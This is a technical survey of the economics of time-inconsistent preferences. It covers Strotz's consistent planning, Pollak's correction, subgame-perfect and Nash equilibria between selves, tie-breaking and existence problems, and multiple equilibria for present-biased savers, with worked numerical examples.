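With separate periods, the closest equivalent is a self that divides a fixed amount between its own period and the next one. This is the case in which the next self absorbs the change. The resulting plan of 6.86, 3.43, 1.71 is what a person with β = 1 and δ = ½ would choose. Such a person would give the third period a weight of ¼, but the first self gives it ½.

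Strotz knew that a model with periods could lead to a different theory. In a footnote, he distinguishes a person who chooses consumption for one period at a time from someone who chooses for two periods together and divides the amount between them. He writes that only the two-period version is comparable with his continuous model. He thought a theory of single-period choices looked more complex and less fruitful, and he had not finished working on it.

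The difference between the theories grows with the number of periods. Suppose the person with β = ½ and δ = 1 has food for 53 weeks and chooses once a week. If the next self always absorbs the change, consumption halves every week. She eats half of the food in the first week and acts as if utility a year ahead had a weight of 1/2⁵², although her true weight is ½. Under backward induction with logarithmic utility, she instead eats 1/27 of the food in the first week.

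### Pollak's correction

In *Consistent Planning* (1968), Pollak challenged the formula. Encarnacion describes Pollak's procedure in *A Simple Solution to the Strotz Consistency Problem*. Pollak keeps the true discount function, lets the person revise her plan at a finite number of dates, and finds her path by backward induction. He then lets the number of decision dates grow without limit and assumes that the resulting paths approach a single path.

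Backward induction contradicts step 2 of Strotz's derivation. A self that eats more can leave a smaller stock instead of making up for it within the same short interval, and all the later selves will respond by eating less. How much the present self minds this depends on how it values consumption at all those dates, so the whole discount function matters, not just its slope at the start.

Pollak tested Strotz's solution with logarithmic utility, for which the sophisticated path is the same as the naive one. The naive path is easy to work out, and it differs from Strotz's. Suppose the stock earns no interest and u does not depend on the calendar date. With m years left, the naive person plans consumption in proportion to the discount weights. She therefore consumes at the rate K/Λ(m), where K is the remaining stock and Λ(m) is the total of the weights λ(s) from s = 0 to m.

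Two things then change her consumption as time passes. The stock falls at the rate 1/Λ(m), which lowers consumption. The remaining time also gets shorter, so she eats a larger share of the stock, which raises consumption at the rate λ(m)/Λ(m). On balance, consumption falls at the rate

[1 − λ(m)]/Λ(m).

This is an average of her discount rates at all distances from 0 to m, weighted by λ. Strotz's formula uses only the rate at distance 0. The two are equal for every m only when the discount rate is constant, which is the harmony case.

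The hyperbolic function λ(s) = 1/(1 + s), with s in years, has a discount rate that falls from 100% a year now to 9% at a distance of ten years. When ten years remain, the average rate is 38%. A person who follows Strotz's formula consumes 63% of a ten-year stock in the first year, while Pollak's sophisticated agent consumes 35%. The precommitted plan would use 29%.

*Consumption and Portfolio Rules for Time-Inconsistent Investors* (2009) finds that, in general, no constant discount rate reproduces the behavior of a naive or sophisticated investor with logarithmic utility who divides her wealth between safe and risky assets. The formula picks the wrong rate, and replacing it with another constant rate may not fix the problem.

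The food example offers a more direct reason to side with Pollak. Strotz wanted the best plan among those that the person will actually follow. The second self will follow any plan that divides the remaining food two to one, which includes 6.86, 3.43, 1.71, as well as 4.8, 4.8, 2.4 and 6, 4, 2. The first self prefers 6, 4, 2 to the plan that starts with 6.86 by about 0.02 units of utility, and to the one that starts with 4.8 by about 0.04. Of all the plans that the second self would carry out, 6, 4, 2 is the best for the first self, so the formula picks the wrong plan by Strotz's own description of the goal.

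### Objections to the correction

Encarnacion agreed that the formula was wrong but rejected Pollak's replacement. He argued that Pollak's path is consistent only because, at every decision date, later choices are already restricted to certain continuations. That would be a kind of precommitment, and a person who could precommit would not need consistent planning.

The objection seems to mistake a prediction for a restriction. The second self can divide its 6 units equally, but the first self ignores that division because it knows the second self will prefer 4 and 2.

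In his own proposal, he keeps Strotz's idea of switching to a constant discount rate, but chooses the rate that leaves the total weight on the whole planning period unchanged, so that the present keeps its original importance relative to the future. In the food example, the weights 1, ½ and ½ add up to 2. The constant-rate weights with the same total are 1, 0.618 and 0.382, and the plan is 6, 3.71, 2.29.

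In period 2, the second self has 6 units and, by its actual preferences, would rather eat 4 than 3.71. If it applied Encarnacion's rule afresh to the two remaining periods, it would also choose 4 and 2. The plan lasts only if the person permanently replaces the old discount function with the new one. Strotz thought that upbringing could bring about this change, but the person would then no longer have a conflict to plan around.

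Later writers mostly sided with Pollak. Encarnacion reports that Strotz apparently accepted the criticism. Tyson (2007), in *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner*, writes that others soon found Strotz's analysis of the sophisticated agent defective, and that the correction led to a long and productive debate about equilibrium between selves. Later work kept the rest of the framework, including the discount function that shifts with the present and the distinction between people who foresee the shift and people who don't.

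Ekeland and Lazrak (2008), in *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent*, also let the decision-maker at each moment control a short interval of time. But they hold fixed the later decision-makers' strategy, which gives consumption as a function of the capital stock, and they say this directly answers Pollak's criticism.

*On Time-Consistent Solution to Time-Inconsistent Linear-Quadratic Optimal Control* describes Strotz's solution as essentially a closed-loop strategy rather than an open-loop one. This fits his stated aim, because a person can't know which plans she will follow without asking how her later selves would respond, but it conflicts with his equations, which hold consumption outside the interval at its planned level. Strotz never formally defined an equilibrium, which may be why both readings are possible.

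### When a closed-loop equilibrium is also open-loop

The two kinds of equilibrium sometimes coincide. He and Zhou state that a closed-loop equilibrium is also an open-loop equilibrium if its actions do not depend on the state. If each later self's action is the same at every level of wealth, a departure today has no effect on later actions. Holding the rules fixed is then the same as holding the actions fixed, so a self that can't gain by departing in one case can't gain in the other.

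In the food example, the closed-loop amount eaten in each period depends on how much food is left, but the share eaten does not, so the open-loop equilibrium in shares gave the closed-loop path 6, 4, 2. The same is true of any power utility function, except where uncertain wages or borrowing limits make the best share vary with wealth.

He and Zhou also describe a way of measuring actions that always works. Starting from any closed-loop equilibrium, each self chooses how far to depart from its rule. In the food example, the second self would choose a number v and eat v plus two-thirds of what it finds. If every self chooses v = 0, consumption still responds to wealth, because the response is part of the definition of v. The original rules form a closed-loop equilibrium exactly when this schedule of zeros is an open-loop equilibrium from every starting point. But we need to know the equilibrium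 rules before we can define v, so this does not help us find them.

The general rule does not work in reverse. The schedule 4.8, 4.8, with the last self taking the rest, is an open-loop equilibrium for a person who starts with 12 units. We could turn it into rules that tell the first two selves to eat 4.8 units whatever they find. If the first self followed its rule, the second would find 7.2 units and want to eat 4.8. But if the first ate only 3, the second would find 9 and want to eat 6. The rule gives the right action only at the level of wealth that the schedule produces.

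## Nash equilibrium, subgame perfection, and existence with finitely many selves

The rule "eat 4.8 units whatever you find" is best for the second self only on the planned path. It can therefore be part of an equilibrium only if a rule need not be best in situations that the plan never reaches.

Pollak's answer was yes. In his version, each self's rule must be best for that self whatever earlier selves have done. Kodritsch (2013), in *Essays on Bargaining Theory and Welfare when Preferences are Time-Inconsistent*, gives a general definition. A history h is a record of all the actions taken so far, and a strategy profile s names an action after every possible history. The profile is an equilibrium if, after every history h and for every action a available there,

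U(h; s) ≥ U(h, a; s).

Here U is the utility of the self that moves after h. The left side is its utility if it and all its successors follow s, and the right side is its utility if it takes the action a instead and its successors follow s from there. The economist Steven Goldman named this the Strotz-Pollak equilibrium in 1980. It is the subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game between selves.

In 1973, Peleg and Yaari proposed a weaker condition, requiring only that no self gain by deviating alone from the path that starts at the given initial state. Ferreira and Maschler (1992), in *Credible Equilibria in Games with Utilities Changing During the Play*, identify this as an ordinary Nash equilibrium in which each self is a separate player. Each self's rule must be optimal in the situation that self reaches on the path, but it can prescribe anything elsewhere. The two rules that prescribe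 eating 4.8 units meet this condition but fail Pollak's.

Many other plans for the 12 units are also Nash equilibria. Suppose the second self's rule is to eat 6 units if it finds 9, and otherwise to eat everything and leave the third self nothing. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the first self can do no better than eat 3 units and leave 9. The second self then wants to eat 6. The path 3, 6, 3 is therefore a Nash equilibrium path, although the path 6, 4, 2 would give the first self about 0.29 more units of utility. The same kind of threat supports any first-period amount between 0 and 12, as long as the second self splits the remainder two to one. Pollak's condition leaves only 6, 4, 2, because a second self that found an unexpected amount would not choose to eat all of it and leave nothing for the third self.

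### Two selves who agree

A Nash equilibrium can be bad even when the selves have the same preferences. Suppose two selves choose A or B in turn and always receive the same payoff as each other.

| | Self 2 chooses A | Self 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Self 1 chooses A** | 1 | 0 |
| **Self 1 chooses B** | 0 | 2 |

The schedule A, A is an open-loop equilibrium, since either self would lower its payoff from 1 to 0 by switching alone. It is also the path of a closed-loop Nash equilibrium. If self 2's rule is "choose A whatever self 1 did", self 1 gets 1 from A and 0 from B, so it chooses A, and A is a best reply for self 2.

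But if self 1 did choose B, self 2 would want to choose B too. Subgame perfection requires self 2 to copy self 1's choice. Self 1 foresees this and chooses B, and both receive 2. In another Nash equilibrium with the same outcome, self 1 chooses B expecting self 2 to choose B regardless. This one isn't subgame perfect, because self 2 would choose A if self 1 chose A.

These selves agree completely, so time inconsistency does not cause the bad outcome. A single planner who chose both actions would pick B, B. The bad outcome is a Nash equilibrium only because we treat the person as separate players and test one player's deviation at a time. Subgame perfection excludes A, A only because self 2 can see what self 1 did. Otherwise, self 2 would have only one situation to plan for.

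Ferreira and Maschler see this as a reason to reject Peleg and Yaari's concept. Nash equilibrium requires only that no player can gain by deviating alone, but several selves of the same person can easily change course together, "because they are all the same individual". Allowing every joint deviation would go too far, however, since a later self may not cooperate. In one of their examples, a young person can spend her money on holidays or save it. If she saves, her older self can spend the savings on travel or on a home for the aged.

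| | Young self's utility | Old self's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Save, then travel | 20 | 10 |
| Save, then home for the aged | 5 | 100 |

Holidays now are worth 10 to the young self. She would like both selves to switch to saving and then travelling, but the older self would choose the home, so the young self takes the holidays. Ferreira and Maschler count a joint departure only if it is credible, which roughly means that none of the selves who have to carry it out would then depart from it. An equilibrium that survives all credible departures always exists in the finite games they study. If preferences don't change during the game, their concept reduces to the Nash equilibrium between whole persons. The A-B game has only one whole person, so the outcome is B, B.

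### When there is exactly one solution

With finitely many selves, each with finitely many options, backward induction always produces a subgame-perfect equilibrium, because each self can compare its options one by one. Kodritsch shows that the solution is unique if no self is ever indifferent between two different paths that are still open to it. A weaker condition is sufficient, namely that every self has exactly one best option in every situation.

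The food example fails Kodritsch's condition because a second self that finds 6 units is indifferent between some small helping and some large one. Its choice still meets the weaker condition, since only a helping of 4 is best. Laibson's savers also meet the weaker condition over any finite number of periods. Blackorby and colleagues proved that sophisticated solutions exist and are unique in their model of a consumer. Over an infinite horizon, there is no last self to start from, and many equilibria can exist even without ties.

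A unique solution can still be bad for every self. In an example of Kodritsch's, a person with β = ½ and δ = 1 has to do something once, on one of three days. We can think of it as a trip that the person enjoys on the day and pays for later.

| Day of the trip | Enjoyment | Bill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |

On day 2, going at once is worth 5 − 4 = 1 and waiting is worth ½, so the second self would go. The first self values that trip at ½ × (5 − 8) = −1.5, so it prefers to go on day 1, which it values at −½. All three selves would rather have the trip on day 3, which the first two value at ½ and the third at 1, whereas each values the day-1 trip at −½. Subgame perfection removes the bad outcome in the A-B game because self 2 wants to cooperate once self 1 has chosen B. It doesn't do so here because the second self would go on day 2 if the first self waited.

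Lowering the enjoyment of the day 2 trip from 5 to 4.5 creates a tie, because the second self then values going and waiting equally, at ½. If the first self expects the second to go, it leaves on day 1 as before. If it expects the second to wait, it waits too, and the trip takes place on day 3. Both outcomes are subgame perfect, and all three selves prefer the trip on day 3. Kodritsch points out that a single tie can produce two ranked solutions like these.

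Ties in a later self's ranking matter because the selves disagree. If every self ranked the remaining paths the same way, an earlier self would be indifferent whenever a later one was, and would not care how the later self broke the tie.

### Backward induction with a rule for ties

Strotz's goal is to find the best plan among those the person will actually follow, which suggests how to break a tie. If her later self would follow either of two plans, both are available, and she can count on the one she likes better now. In the trip example, the second self therefore waits. Siniscalchi (2010), in *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity*, defines consistent planning as a refinement of backward induction with a specific tie-breaking rule. Asheim (1997), in *Individual and Collective Time-Consistency*, also argues that consistent planning requires a stricter condition than subgame perfection.

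The procedure does not depend on discounting. Siniscalchi applies it to a person who dislikes unknown odds and judges every option by its lowest possible expected payoff. An urn holds 90 balls, 30 of them amber and the rest blue or green in unknown proportions. Someone draws one ball. The person can take a safe option, which pays ½ if the ball is amber or blue and 1 if it is green, or a gamble, which also pays 1 for green. If she gambles and the ball is not green, she learns this and then bets on amber or blue for a prize of 1.

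In advance, the gamble is worth at least 2/3 if she will bet on blue, because 60 of the balls are blue or green. It is worth only 1/3 if she will bet on amber, since there may be no green balls. The safe option is worth 1/2, so she would like to gamble and then bet on blue. But once she knows that the ball is not green, amber has a chance of at least 1/3, while blue may have no chance, so she would bet on amber. A consistent planner foresees this and takes the safe option.

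Siniscalchi shows that we could detect this foresight from her initial choices. She would value a gamble that let her bet on either colour no more than one that restricted her to amber, although she would pay extra for one that restricted her to blue. She must therefore expect to bet on amber if both colours are available.

This test works when the later self strictly prefers one option, and Siniscalchi covers ties with a separate assumption. The separate assumption is needed because the theory is meant to allow for the common preference for known odds over unknown ones. Under conditions that almost all the standard models satisfy, an assumption about foresight strong enough to settle ties as well would rule out that preference.

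### How a tie can remove the best choice

When there are infinitely many options, an earlier self may have no best choice if a later self breaks a tie the wrong way. Suppose self 1 picks a number a between 0 and 1. Self 2 sees it and picks b, which is either 0 or 1. Self 1's utility is a − 2b, and self 2's is b(a − ½).

Self 2 chooses b = 1 if a is above ½ and b = 0 if a is below ½. At a = ½ it is indifferent. Self 1's payoff is therefore a if a is below ½, and a − 2, which is at most −1, if a is above ½. So self 1 wants a to be as close to ½ as possible without leading self 2 to choose b = 1.

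If self 2 breaks the tie by choosing 0, then a = ½ is self 1's best choice and gives it ½. If self 2 chooses 1 instead, a = ½ gives self 1 only −1.5. Self 1 can get 0.49 by choosing 0.49, but 0.499 is better, and it can always do better by moving closer to ½, so no choice is best. Tossing a coin at the tie doesn't help, since any chance of b = 1 makes ½ worse than some number just below it. The only equilibrium therefore has self 2 breaking the tie in self 1's favour.

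A continuous function on a closed interval always has a highest point. Self 1's utility is continuous in a and b, but self 2's reply jumps at a = ½, so self 1's utility given that reply also jumps there. Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis note in *Liberal parentalism* that such jumps in later selves' replies can leave an earlier self without a best choice.

Such jumps can occur in ordinary saving problems when a self's utility, as a function of its spending, has two peaks. If the peaks are equally high at some level of wealth, the self is indifferent between spending a lot and spending a little. As wealth crosses that level, the other peak becomes higher and the self's spending jumps.

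### Peleg and Yaari's counterexample

Breaking ties in favour of the earlier self solves the problem when there are two selves. With more, two earlier selves may want a tie broken in opposite ways. Peleg and Yaari found a case in which no consistent plan exists for this reason, and Gul and Pesendorfer give a simple version with four periods, in which utility equals the amount consumed, β = ½ and δ = 1.

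1. The first self chooses a number γ between 0.4 and 0.8 and consumes 1 − γ.
2. The second self can consume 0.4, in which case consumption is 1 in each of the last two periods. Or it can consume 1 and leave the third self a choice.
3. The third self, if it has the choice, can consume γ now and nothing in the last period, or nothing now and 1 in the last period.
4. The fourth self has no choice to make.

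The third self values the last period's unit at ½. It waits for that unit if γ is below ½, takes γ if γ is above ½, and is indifferent if γ equals ½.

If the third self waits, the second self gets 1.5 from consuming 1 and 0.4 + ½ × 2 = 1.4 from consuming 0.4, so it consumes 1. If the third self takes γ, consuming 1 is worth 1 + γ/2, which is less than 1.4 for any γ below 0.8, so the second self consumes 0.4.

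| γ | Resulting path | First self's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Below ½ | 1 − γ, 1, 0, 1 | 2 − γ |
| Above ½ (and below 0.8) | 1 − γ, 0.4, 1, 1 | 2.2 − γ |

The first self's best choice of γ below ½ is 0.4, which gives it 1.6. It can do better by choosing a γ just above ½, where its payoff approaches 1.7 as γ gets closer to ½. At exactly ½ the third self is indifferent, and the second self would like the third self to wait. If the third self does wait, the second self consumes 1 and the first self gets only 1.5, so the first self has no best choice.

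The first self would have a best choice if the third self broke the tie by taking γ. The second self would then consume 0.4, and the first would get exactly 1.7 from γ = ½. But the third self cannot always break ties this way. Suppose the first self has already consumed ½, and the second self chooses γ between 0.4 and 0.5. It consumes γ + ½ and leaves the third self the same choice between γ now and 1 later. As long as the third self waits, the second self's utility is γ + 1, so it wants to raise γ to ½. If the third self took the ½ there, the second self's utility would drop from 1.5 to 1.25, and the second self would have no best choice.

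In both problems, the third self can face a choice between ½ now and 1 later after past consumption of ½ and then 1. For its predecessors' problems to have solutions, it must take the ½ in the first problem and wait for the 1 in the second. Gul and Pesendorfer conclude that no tie-breaking rule based only on past consumption always works. Peleg and Yaari restored existence by letting a self's behavior also depend on the options its predecessors had faced.

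Gul and Pesendorfer turned the example into a general theorem. They assume that utility is continuous and increasing, and that neighbouring selves can disagree even when the stakes are tiny. Beta-delta preferences with β below 1 meet the second condition whenever more consumption is better. Under these assumptions, if there are more than three periods, some decision problem has no consistent plan.

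Some such people can still have a plan. The theorem covers all possible menus of options, including contrived ones like those above. The 12 units of food would cause no difficulty if they had to last ten periods, because each self would still have a single best choice.

### Goldman's theorem

The counterexample worried people because its preferences and options are so well behaved. Goldman's *Consistent Plans* (1980) addressed the worry by giving sufficient conditions for a Strotz-Pollak equilibrium to exist. According to Kodritsch, the theorem covers a general class of finite-horizon problems. In 1985, Christopher Harris proved a similar result for games in which players move one at a time and see everything that has happened, which includes the game between selves. His theorem requires continuous utility, and each player's options must form a closed and bounded set that changes continuously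 with earlier choices.

These theorems don't contradict Peleg and Yaari, because subgame perfection leaves a self free to break a tie either way. Gul and Pesendorfer's example has a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which the third self takes γ at the tie. The first self chooses γ = ½, and the path is ½, 0.4, 1, 1. The example has no equilibrium in which every self breaks ties in favour of the self immediately before it.

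One way to prove existence is to postpone breaking ties. We work backwards and record, for each history, every continuation that the remaining selves could play in equilibrium. In the game with a and b, we would record both b = 0 and b = 1 at the tie. Under the continuity conditions, the limit of a sequence of such continuations is also in the record. If an earlier self can get ever closer to some level of utility, the record therefore contains a continuation that reaches it. We then work forwards and break each tie as the earlier choices require.

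The rules may, however, have to depend on the past in complicated ways. Bernheim and Ray (1986), in *On the Existence of Markov-Consistent Plans Under Production Uncertainty*, point out that consistent plans generally do not exist if current decisions can depend on the past only through the current state. The two problems with γ show why. They can be combined into one game, in which a still earlier self's choice leads to one or the other. In both branches, the third self may face a choice between ½ now and 1 later, and a Markov strategy must prescribe the same choice in each. One option leaves the first self without a best choice in one branch, and the other leaves the second self without a best choice in the other branch.

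Bernheim and Ray prove that the problem disappears over a finite horizon if production involves even a small amount of smooth uncertainty, so that a self cannot determine exactly what its successor will find. The game with a and b suggests how this works. Suppose self 2 responds to a plus a random error drawn uniformly from −0.1 to 0.1. The probability that b = 1 then rises gradually from 0 at a = 0.4 to 1 at a = 0.6, so self 1's expected utility no longer jumps, and self 1 does best by choosing a = 0.4. The exact tie has probability zero, so it doesn't matter how self 2 would break it.

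Adding chance events does not always restore the existence of an equilibrium, and in general games with infinitely many options it can eliminate every subgame-perfect equilibrium in which the players do not randomise.

In *The recursive approach to time inconsistency*, Caplin and Leahy (2006) object to using subgame perfection when tastes change. They argue for solving such problems recursively, as economists do in most other areas of dynamics, and prove that a recursively optimal strategy exists in a class of finite-horizon problems with uncertainty.

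### Replacing the jump with a slope

Gul and Pesendorfer also object that, even when the history-dependent solution exists, tiny changes in a person's options may make her behavior and her valuation of a decision problem jump. Economists use continuous quantities largely so that they can apply calculus, which is of little use if the value function jumps.

Their alternative lets the person resist temptation by giving up some utility. In each period, a function measures how tempting each option is. If she chooses an option other than the most tempting one, she loses utility equal to α times the difference in temptation between the two. If α is very large, resisting is hardly ever worthwhile, and she behaves almost exactly like Strotz's sophisticated agent.

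In the game with a and b, suppose that b(a − ½) measures temptation and that the person otherwise wants to maximise a − 2b. When a is above ½, she can give in and get a − 2, or resist and get a − α(a − ½). With α = 100, the value of the problem falls steeply from ½ at a = 0.5 to −1.48 at a = 0.52, where giving in becomes as good as resisting. Because the value falls without a jump, a best choice exists.

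For any finite set of options, a large enough α reproduces the ranking of Strotz's agent exactly. For instance, if a could only be a multiple of 0.01, any α above 200 would make the person give in at every a above ½. Gul and Pesendorfer conclude that no finite set of observed choices could distinguish the two theories.

Restricting choices to multiples of 0.01 would also remove the original existence problem. If self 2 broke the tie at ½ by choosing 1, self 1 would pick 0.49. A self limited to these multiples always has a best choice, but that choice can still depend on how a later self breaks a tie.

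## Saving without a last period: existence and multiple equilibria

Backward induction starts from the last self. A dynasty or a country has no last self, and economists often model individual savers as if they had none either.

The usual replacement is to look for a single rule that is a best response to itself. Suppose that every self eats g(w) when it finds wealth w, whatever the date. Let V(w) be total utility from some date onwards, with later periods discounted by δ alone, when all selves follow this rule. Then

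V(w) = u(g(w)) + δV(R(w − g(w))).

The rule is a stationary Markov equilibrium if, at every level of wealth, c = g(w) maximises

u(c) + βδV(R(w − c)).

"Stationary" means that the rule is the same at every date, and "Markov" means that it depends only on the current state. The equilibrium condition is a fixed-point condition. A guess for g determines V, V determines a best reply, and the guess is an equilibrium if the best reply is g again. Such a condition might have no solution or several.

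When β = 1, the choosing self maximises the same total that V measures, and the two equations combine into the ordinary Bellman equation, which has exactly one solution for V under standard conditions. When β is below 1, the choosing self maximises something else, so the usual proof of uniqueness no longer works.

### Phelps and Pollak's generations

Phelps and Pollak (1968), in *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth*, studied a country in which each generation lives for one period. Each generation cares about all its descendants but gives its own consumption extra weight, expressed by β. It chooses what share of output to leave behind as capital and consumes the rest, taking the shares that later generations will save as given.

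With logarithmic utility we can solve this game in a few lines. Suppose that the present generation consumes a share a of its wealth w, and that every later generation consumes a share m. Consumption k periods ahead is then

m(1 − m)ᵏ⁻¹(1 − a)Rᵏw.

Its logarithm is ln(1 − a) plus terms that the present generation can't affect. The weights on future periods, βδ + βδ² + …, add up to βδ/(1 − δ). The present generation therefore maximises

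ln a + [βδ/(1 − δ)] ln(1 − a),

and its best share is

a = (1 − δ)/(1 − δ + βδ).

The later share m has dropped out, so this is the best reply to any share that the later generations might choose.

With β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95, each generation consumes 7.0% of its wealth in equilibrium, compared with 5% without present bias. Strotz's formula applies the short-run discount rate forever, so it weights each period at 0.665 times the one before and gives a share of 33.5%. If wealth earns no interest, 48% of it remains after ten periods in equilibrium, compared with 60% without present bias and less than 2% under Strotz's formula.

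The share consumed approaches the same value if we solve the game with a last period and then move that period further away. A self consumes 15.8% of its wealth when ten periods follow it, and 7.5% when fifty do.

For power utility, the equilibrium share solves

(1 − m)ᶿ = δR¹⁻ᶿ[1 − (1 − β)m],

which is Laibson's recursive formula from the finite game with the same share on both sides. As long as δR¹⁻ᶿ is below 1, exactly one share between 0 and 1 satisfies it.

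The equilibrium found by taking later saving shares as given is closed-loop as well as open-loop, because the best share is the same at every level of wealth. The same is true of the shares 1/2 and 2/3 in the food example.

### Why everyone may save too little

Now suppose that all generations, including the present one, had to consume the same share m. Leaving out constants, each generation's utility would be

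[1 + βδ/(1 − δ)] ln m + [βδ/(1 − δ)²] ln(1 − m).

With the same numbers as before, this is highest when m is 5.1%. Moving everyone from 7.0% to 5.1% would be worth as much to the present generation as an extra 6% of wealth, and later generations would gain more because they would also inherit more.

The equilibrium can't reach this outcome because each generation controls only its own share. Someone who expected all her descendants to consume 5.1% would still do best by consuming 7.0% herself. Each generation would like the later ones to save more than they want to, and would save a little more itself in exchange, but a rule that depends only on wealth doesn't allow that exchange. When β is above 1, each generation would instead like the later ones to save less than they want to, and every generation saves too much.

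Krusell, Kuruşçu and Smith (2001), in *Equilibrium Welfare and Government Policy with Quasi-Geometric Discounting*, found that a benevolent planner can make undersaving worse. They assumed logarithmic utility and diminishing returns to capital, and gave the planner the same present bias as the households and the same inability to bind its successors. If capital earns a third of national income, β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95, households in a competitive market save 31.0% of output, while the planner saves 24.5%. Without present bias, both would save 31.7%.

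The difference comes from how households and the planner expect extra saving to affect later saving. Both wish their successors would save more, so they value leaving an extra unit partly because their successors will pass some of it on. A household treats the rate of return as fixed, but the planner knows that more capital lowers it. The planner therefore expects its successors to pass on less of the extra unit, and has less reason to save.

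Krusell and colleagues also show that people with logarithmic utility behave identically if their values of β and δ imply the same saving share. Someone with β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95 saves the same share as someone with no present bias and δ = 0.93, though the two would judge a commitment device quite differently. In the three-period example, the matching consistent person needed weights tied to calendar dates, but without a last period an ordinary constant discount rate is enough.

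### When an equilibrium exists

The fixed-share solution depends on a constant return and power utility. For more general saving problems, we need another way to show that some rule is a best reply to itself.

Harris and Laibson's consumer, who has uncertain income and can't borrow, has exactly one smooth equilibrium when the discount function is close enough to exponential. Ekeland and Lazrak, who summarize the result this way, add that the proof appears to depend on income being uncertain. As in finite games, uncertainty can help by smoothing jumps in the next self's behavior.

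Uncertainty about production, like uncertainty about income, can help prove that an equilibrium exists. *Markov Perfect Equilibria in Altruistic Growth Economies with Production Uncertainty* (Bernheim and Ray, 1989) uses it to prove existence over an infinite horizon for very general forms of altruism between generations. Earlier work without uncertainty had needed extremely restrictive assumptions.

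For beta-delta savers, though, Balbus, Reffett and Woźny (2022) proved in *Time-consistent equilibria in dynamic models with recursive payoffs and behavioral discounting* that a stationary Markov equilibrium exists even when returns are certain. In the basic version, they assume that wealth has an upper limit, that utility is continuous, increasing and strictly concave (each extra unit adds less), and that output rises continuously with investment.

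Their proof rewrites the two equations for an equilibrium as one:

V(w) = (1/β) max[u(c) + βδV(R(w − c))] − [(1 − β)/β] u(g(w)).

The first term is the choosing self's objective divided by β. This gives current utility more weight than it has in V, which discounts later periods by δ alone, so the second term subtracts the excess. When β = 1, the second term is zero and the equation reduces to the Bellman equation.

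1. Start with any rule under which saving never falls as wealth rises, and put it into the correction term. The equation then has exactly one solution for V.
2. Find the best replies to that V. If a self is indifferent between two amounts, choose the larger amount of saving.
3. The resulting rule also has saving that never falls with wealth, and it changes continuously, in a suitable sense, as the starting rule changes. A standard fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some rule leads back to itself.

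The second step breaks ties in favour of higher saving, because present-biased selves want their successors to save more. Saving can still jump upwards at some levels of wealth, so a slightly richer self may consume less.

The theorem doesn't extend to every discount function. In the beta-delta model, the selves disagree only about the trade-off between now and the next period. With hyperbolic weights such as 1, 1/2, 1/3, a self also disagrees with its successors about many later trade-offs. For general weights, Balbus and colleagues need returns to be random enough that no exact level of next period's wealth has positive probability, and they note that some cases without such randomness have no stationary Markov equilibrium. Chatterjee and Eyigungor in 2016 and Jaśkiewicz and Nowak in 2021, among others, obtained existence by letting the selves randomise over their choices.

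The existence of an equilibrium is easier to prove if strategies may depend on the whole history. Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter proved in 2014 that a subgame-perfect policy exists in very general environments, even for an agent whose discount function changes with age.

### How expectations can confirm themselves

Existence theorems do not show how many equilibria there are. To see why there might be several, suppose that consumption is steady and a self considers saving one extra unit. With β = 0.7, δ = 0.95 and a return of 20% per period, the value of that unit depends heavily on what later selves will do with it.

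If the next self will eat the whole 1.2 units, the present self values them at 0.665 × 1.2, or about 0.8 of a unit today, so saving the extra unit is not worthwhile. If all later selves will preserve that unit and eat only the interest, saving it provides 0.2 units of consumption in every future period. The present self's weights on those periods add up to 13.3, so this is worth 2.66 units today, and saving is very worthwhile.

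A self who expects its successors to squander what it leaves therefore has a reason to squander its own wealth, and a self who expects them to preserve it has a reason to save. This happens whenever the gross return lies between

1 + (1 − δ)/(βδ) and 1/(βδ).

A self is just willing to save a unit at the lower limit if its successors will keep it for ever, and at the upper limit if the next self will eat it at once. With these numbers the limits are 1.075 and 1.504, so the range covers interest rates from 7.5% to about 50%. When β = 1, the selves agree, both limits equal 1/δ, and the range disappears.

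In *Consumption-Savings Decisions with Quasi-Geometric Discounting*, Krusell and Smith (2002) turned this observation into a theorem for a saver who faces no uncertainty and whose rule may depend only on current wealth. They proved that any level of wealth at which the return falls inside this range can be a resting point, and that infinitely many rules lead to each resting point. If the return is constant and inside the range, every level of wealth can be a resting point.

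The rules they construct are step functions. One example, calculated from their equations, uses logarithmic utility and a 20% return, with the resting point set at 100 units. A self that inherits 100 earns 20 in interest, consumes 20 and leaves 100.

| Inherits | Leaves |
|---|---|
| 94.9 up to 96.3 | 96.3 |
| 96.3 up to 97.3 | 97.3 |
| 97.3 up to 98.1 | 98.1 |
| 98.1 up to 98.6 | 98.6 |
| … | … |
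| 100 to 104.2 | 100 |

The steps go on forever and shrink as they approach 100. A person who starts with 94.9 units moves up one step in each period.

The self that inherits 96.3 should leave 97.3. If it leaves slightly more, its successor still leaves 98.1 and eats the surplus. As we saw, that surplus is worth only about 0.8 as much to the first self as the consumption it gave up.

If the present self leaves slightly less than 97.3, it gains almost nothing today, but its successor leaves 97.3 instead of 98.1, and all later selves are then one step behind. Krusell and Smith chose the steps so that a successor with exactly 97.3 would be indifferent between these two amounts. The present self puts more weight than its successor does on the periods after next, so it strictly prefers the successor to leave 98.1, and it leaves the full 97.3 to make sure of that.

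The jumps work as incentives only because the selves disagree. If the selves shared the same ranking, a self that dropped back whenever its inheritance fell slightly short would be doing something its predecessor didn't mind.

Over a finite horizon, a person's preferences and circumstances determine her choices. Krusell and Smith write that, without a last period, they can't rule out that two identical people in identical situations decide differently. For example, someone who inherits 100 eats 8.4 of her 120 units and leaves 111.6 under the fixed-share rule, but eats 20 and leaves 100 under the staircase.

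### Which way wealth moves

That comparison shows a weakness in the construction. The staircase is an equilibrium on an interval of wealth, here from 94.9 to 104.2, but the theorem doesn't cover a self that wants to leave more than the upper limit. If selves with more than 104.2 units followed the fixed-share rule, the self with 100 would much rather leave 111.6 than stay at 100, and the staircase would no longer be an equilibrium.

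Perhaps some other rule for richer selves could hold it up. Dan Cao and Iván Werning addressed this in 2018, in *Saving and Dissaving with Hyperbolic Discounting*, for a saver who faces a constant interest rate. They gave conditions under which every Markov equilibrium has the person saving at all levels of wealth, or else has her running wealth down at all levels. The interest rate decides which. The threshold for the gross return is

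1 + (1 − δ)/(βδ),

the lower limit of Krusell and Smith's range.

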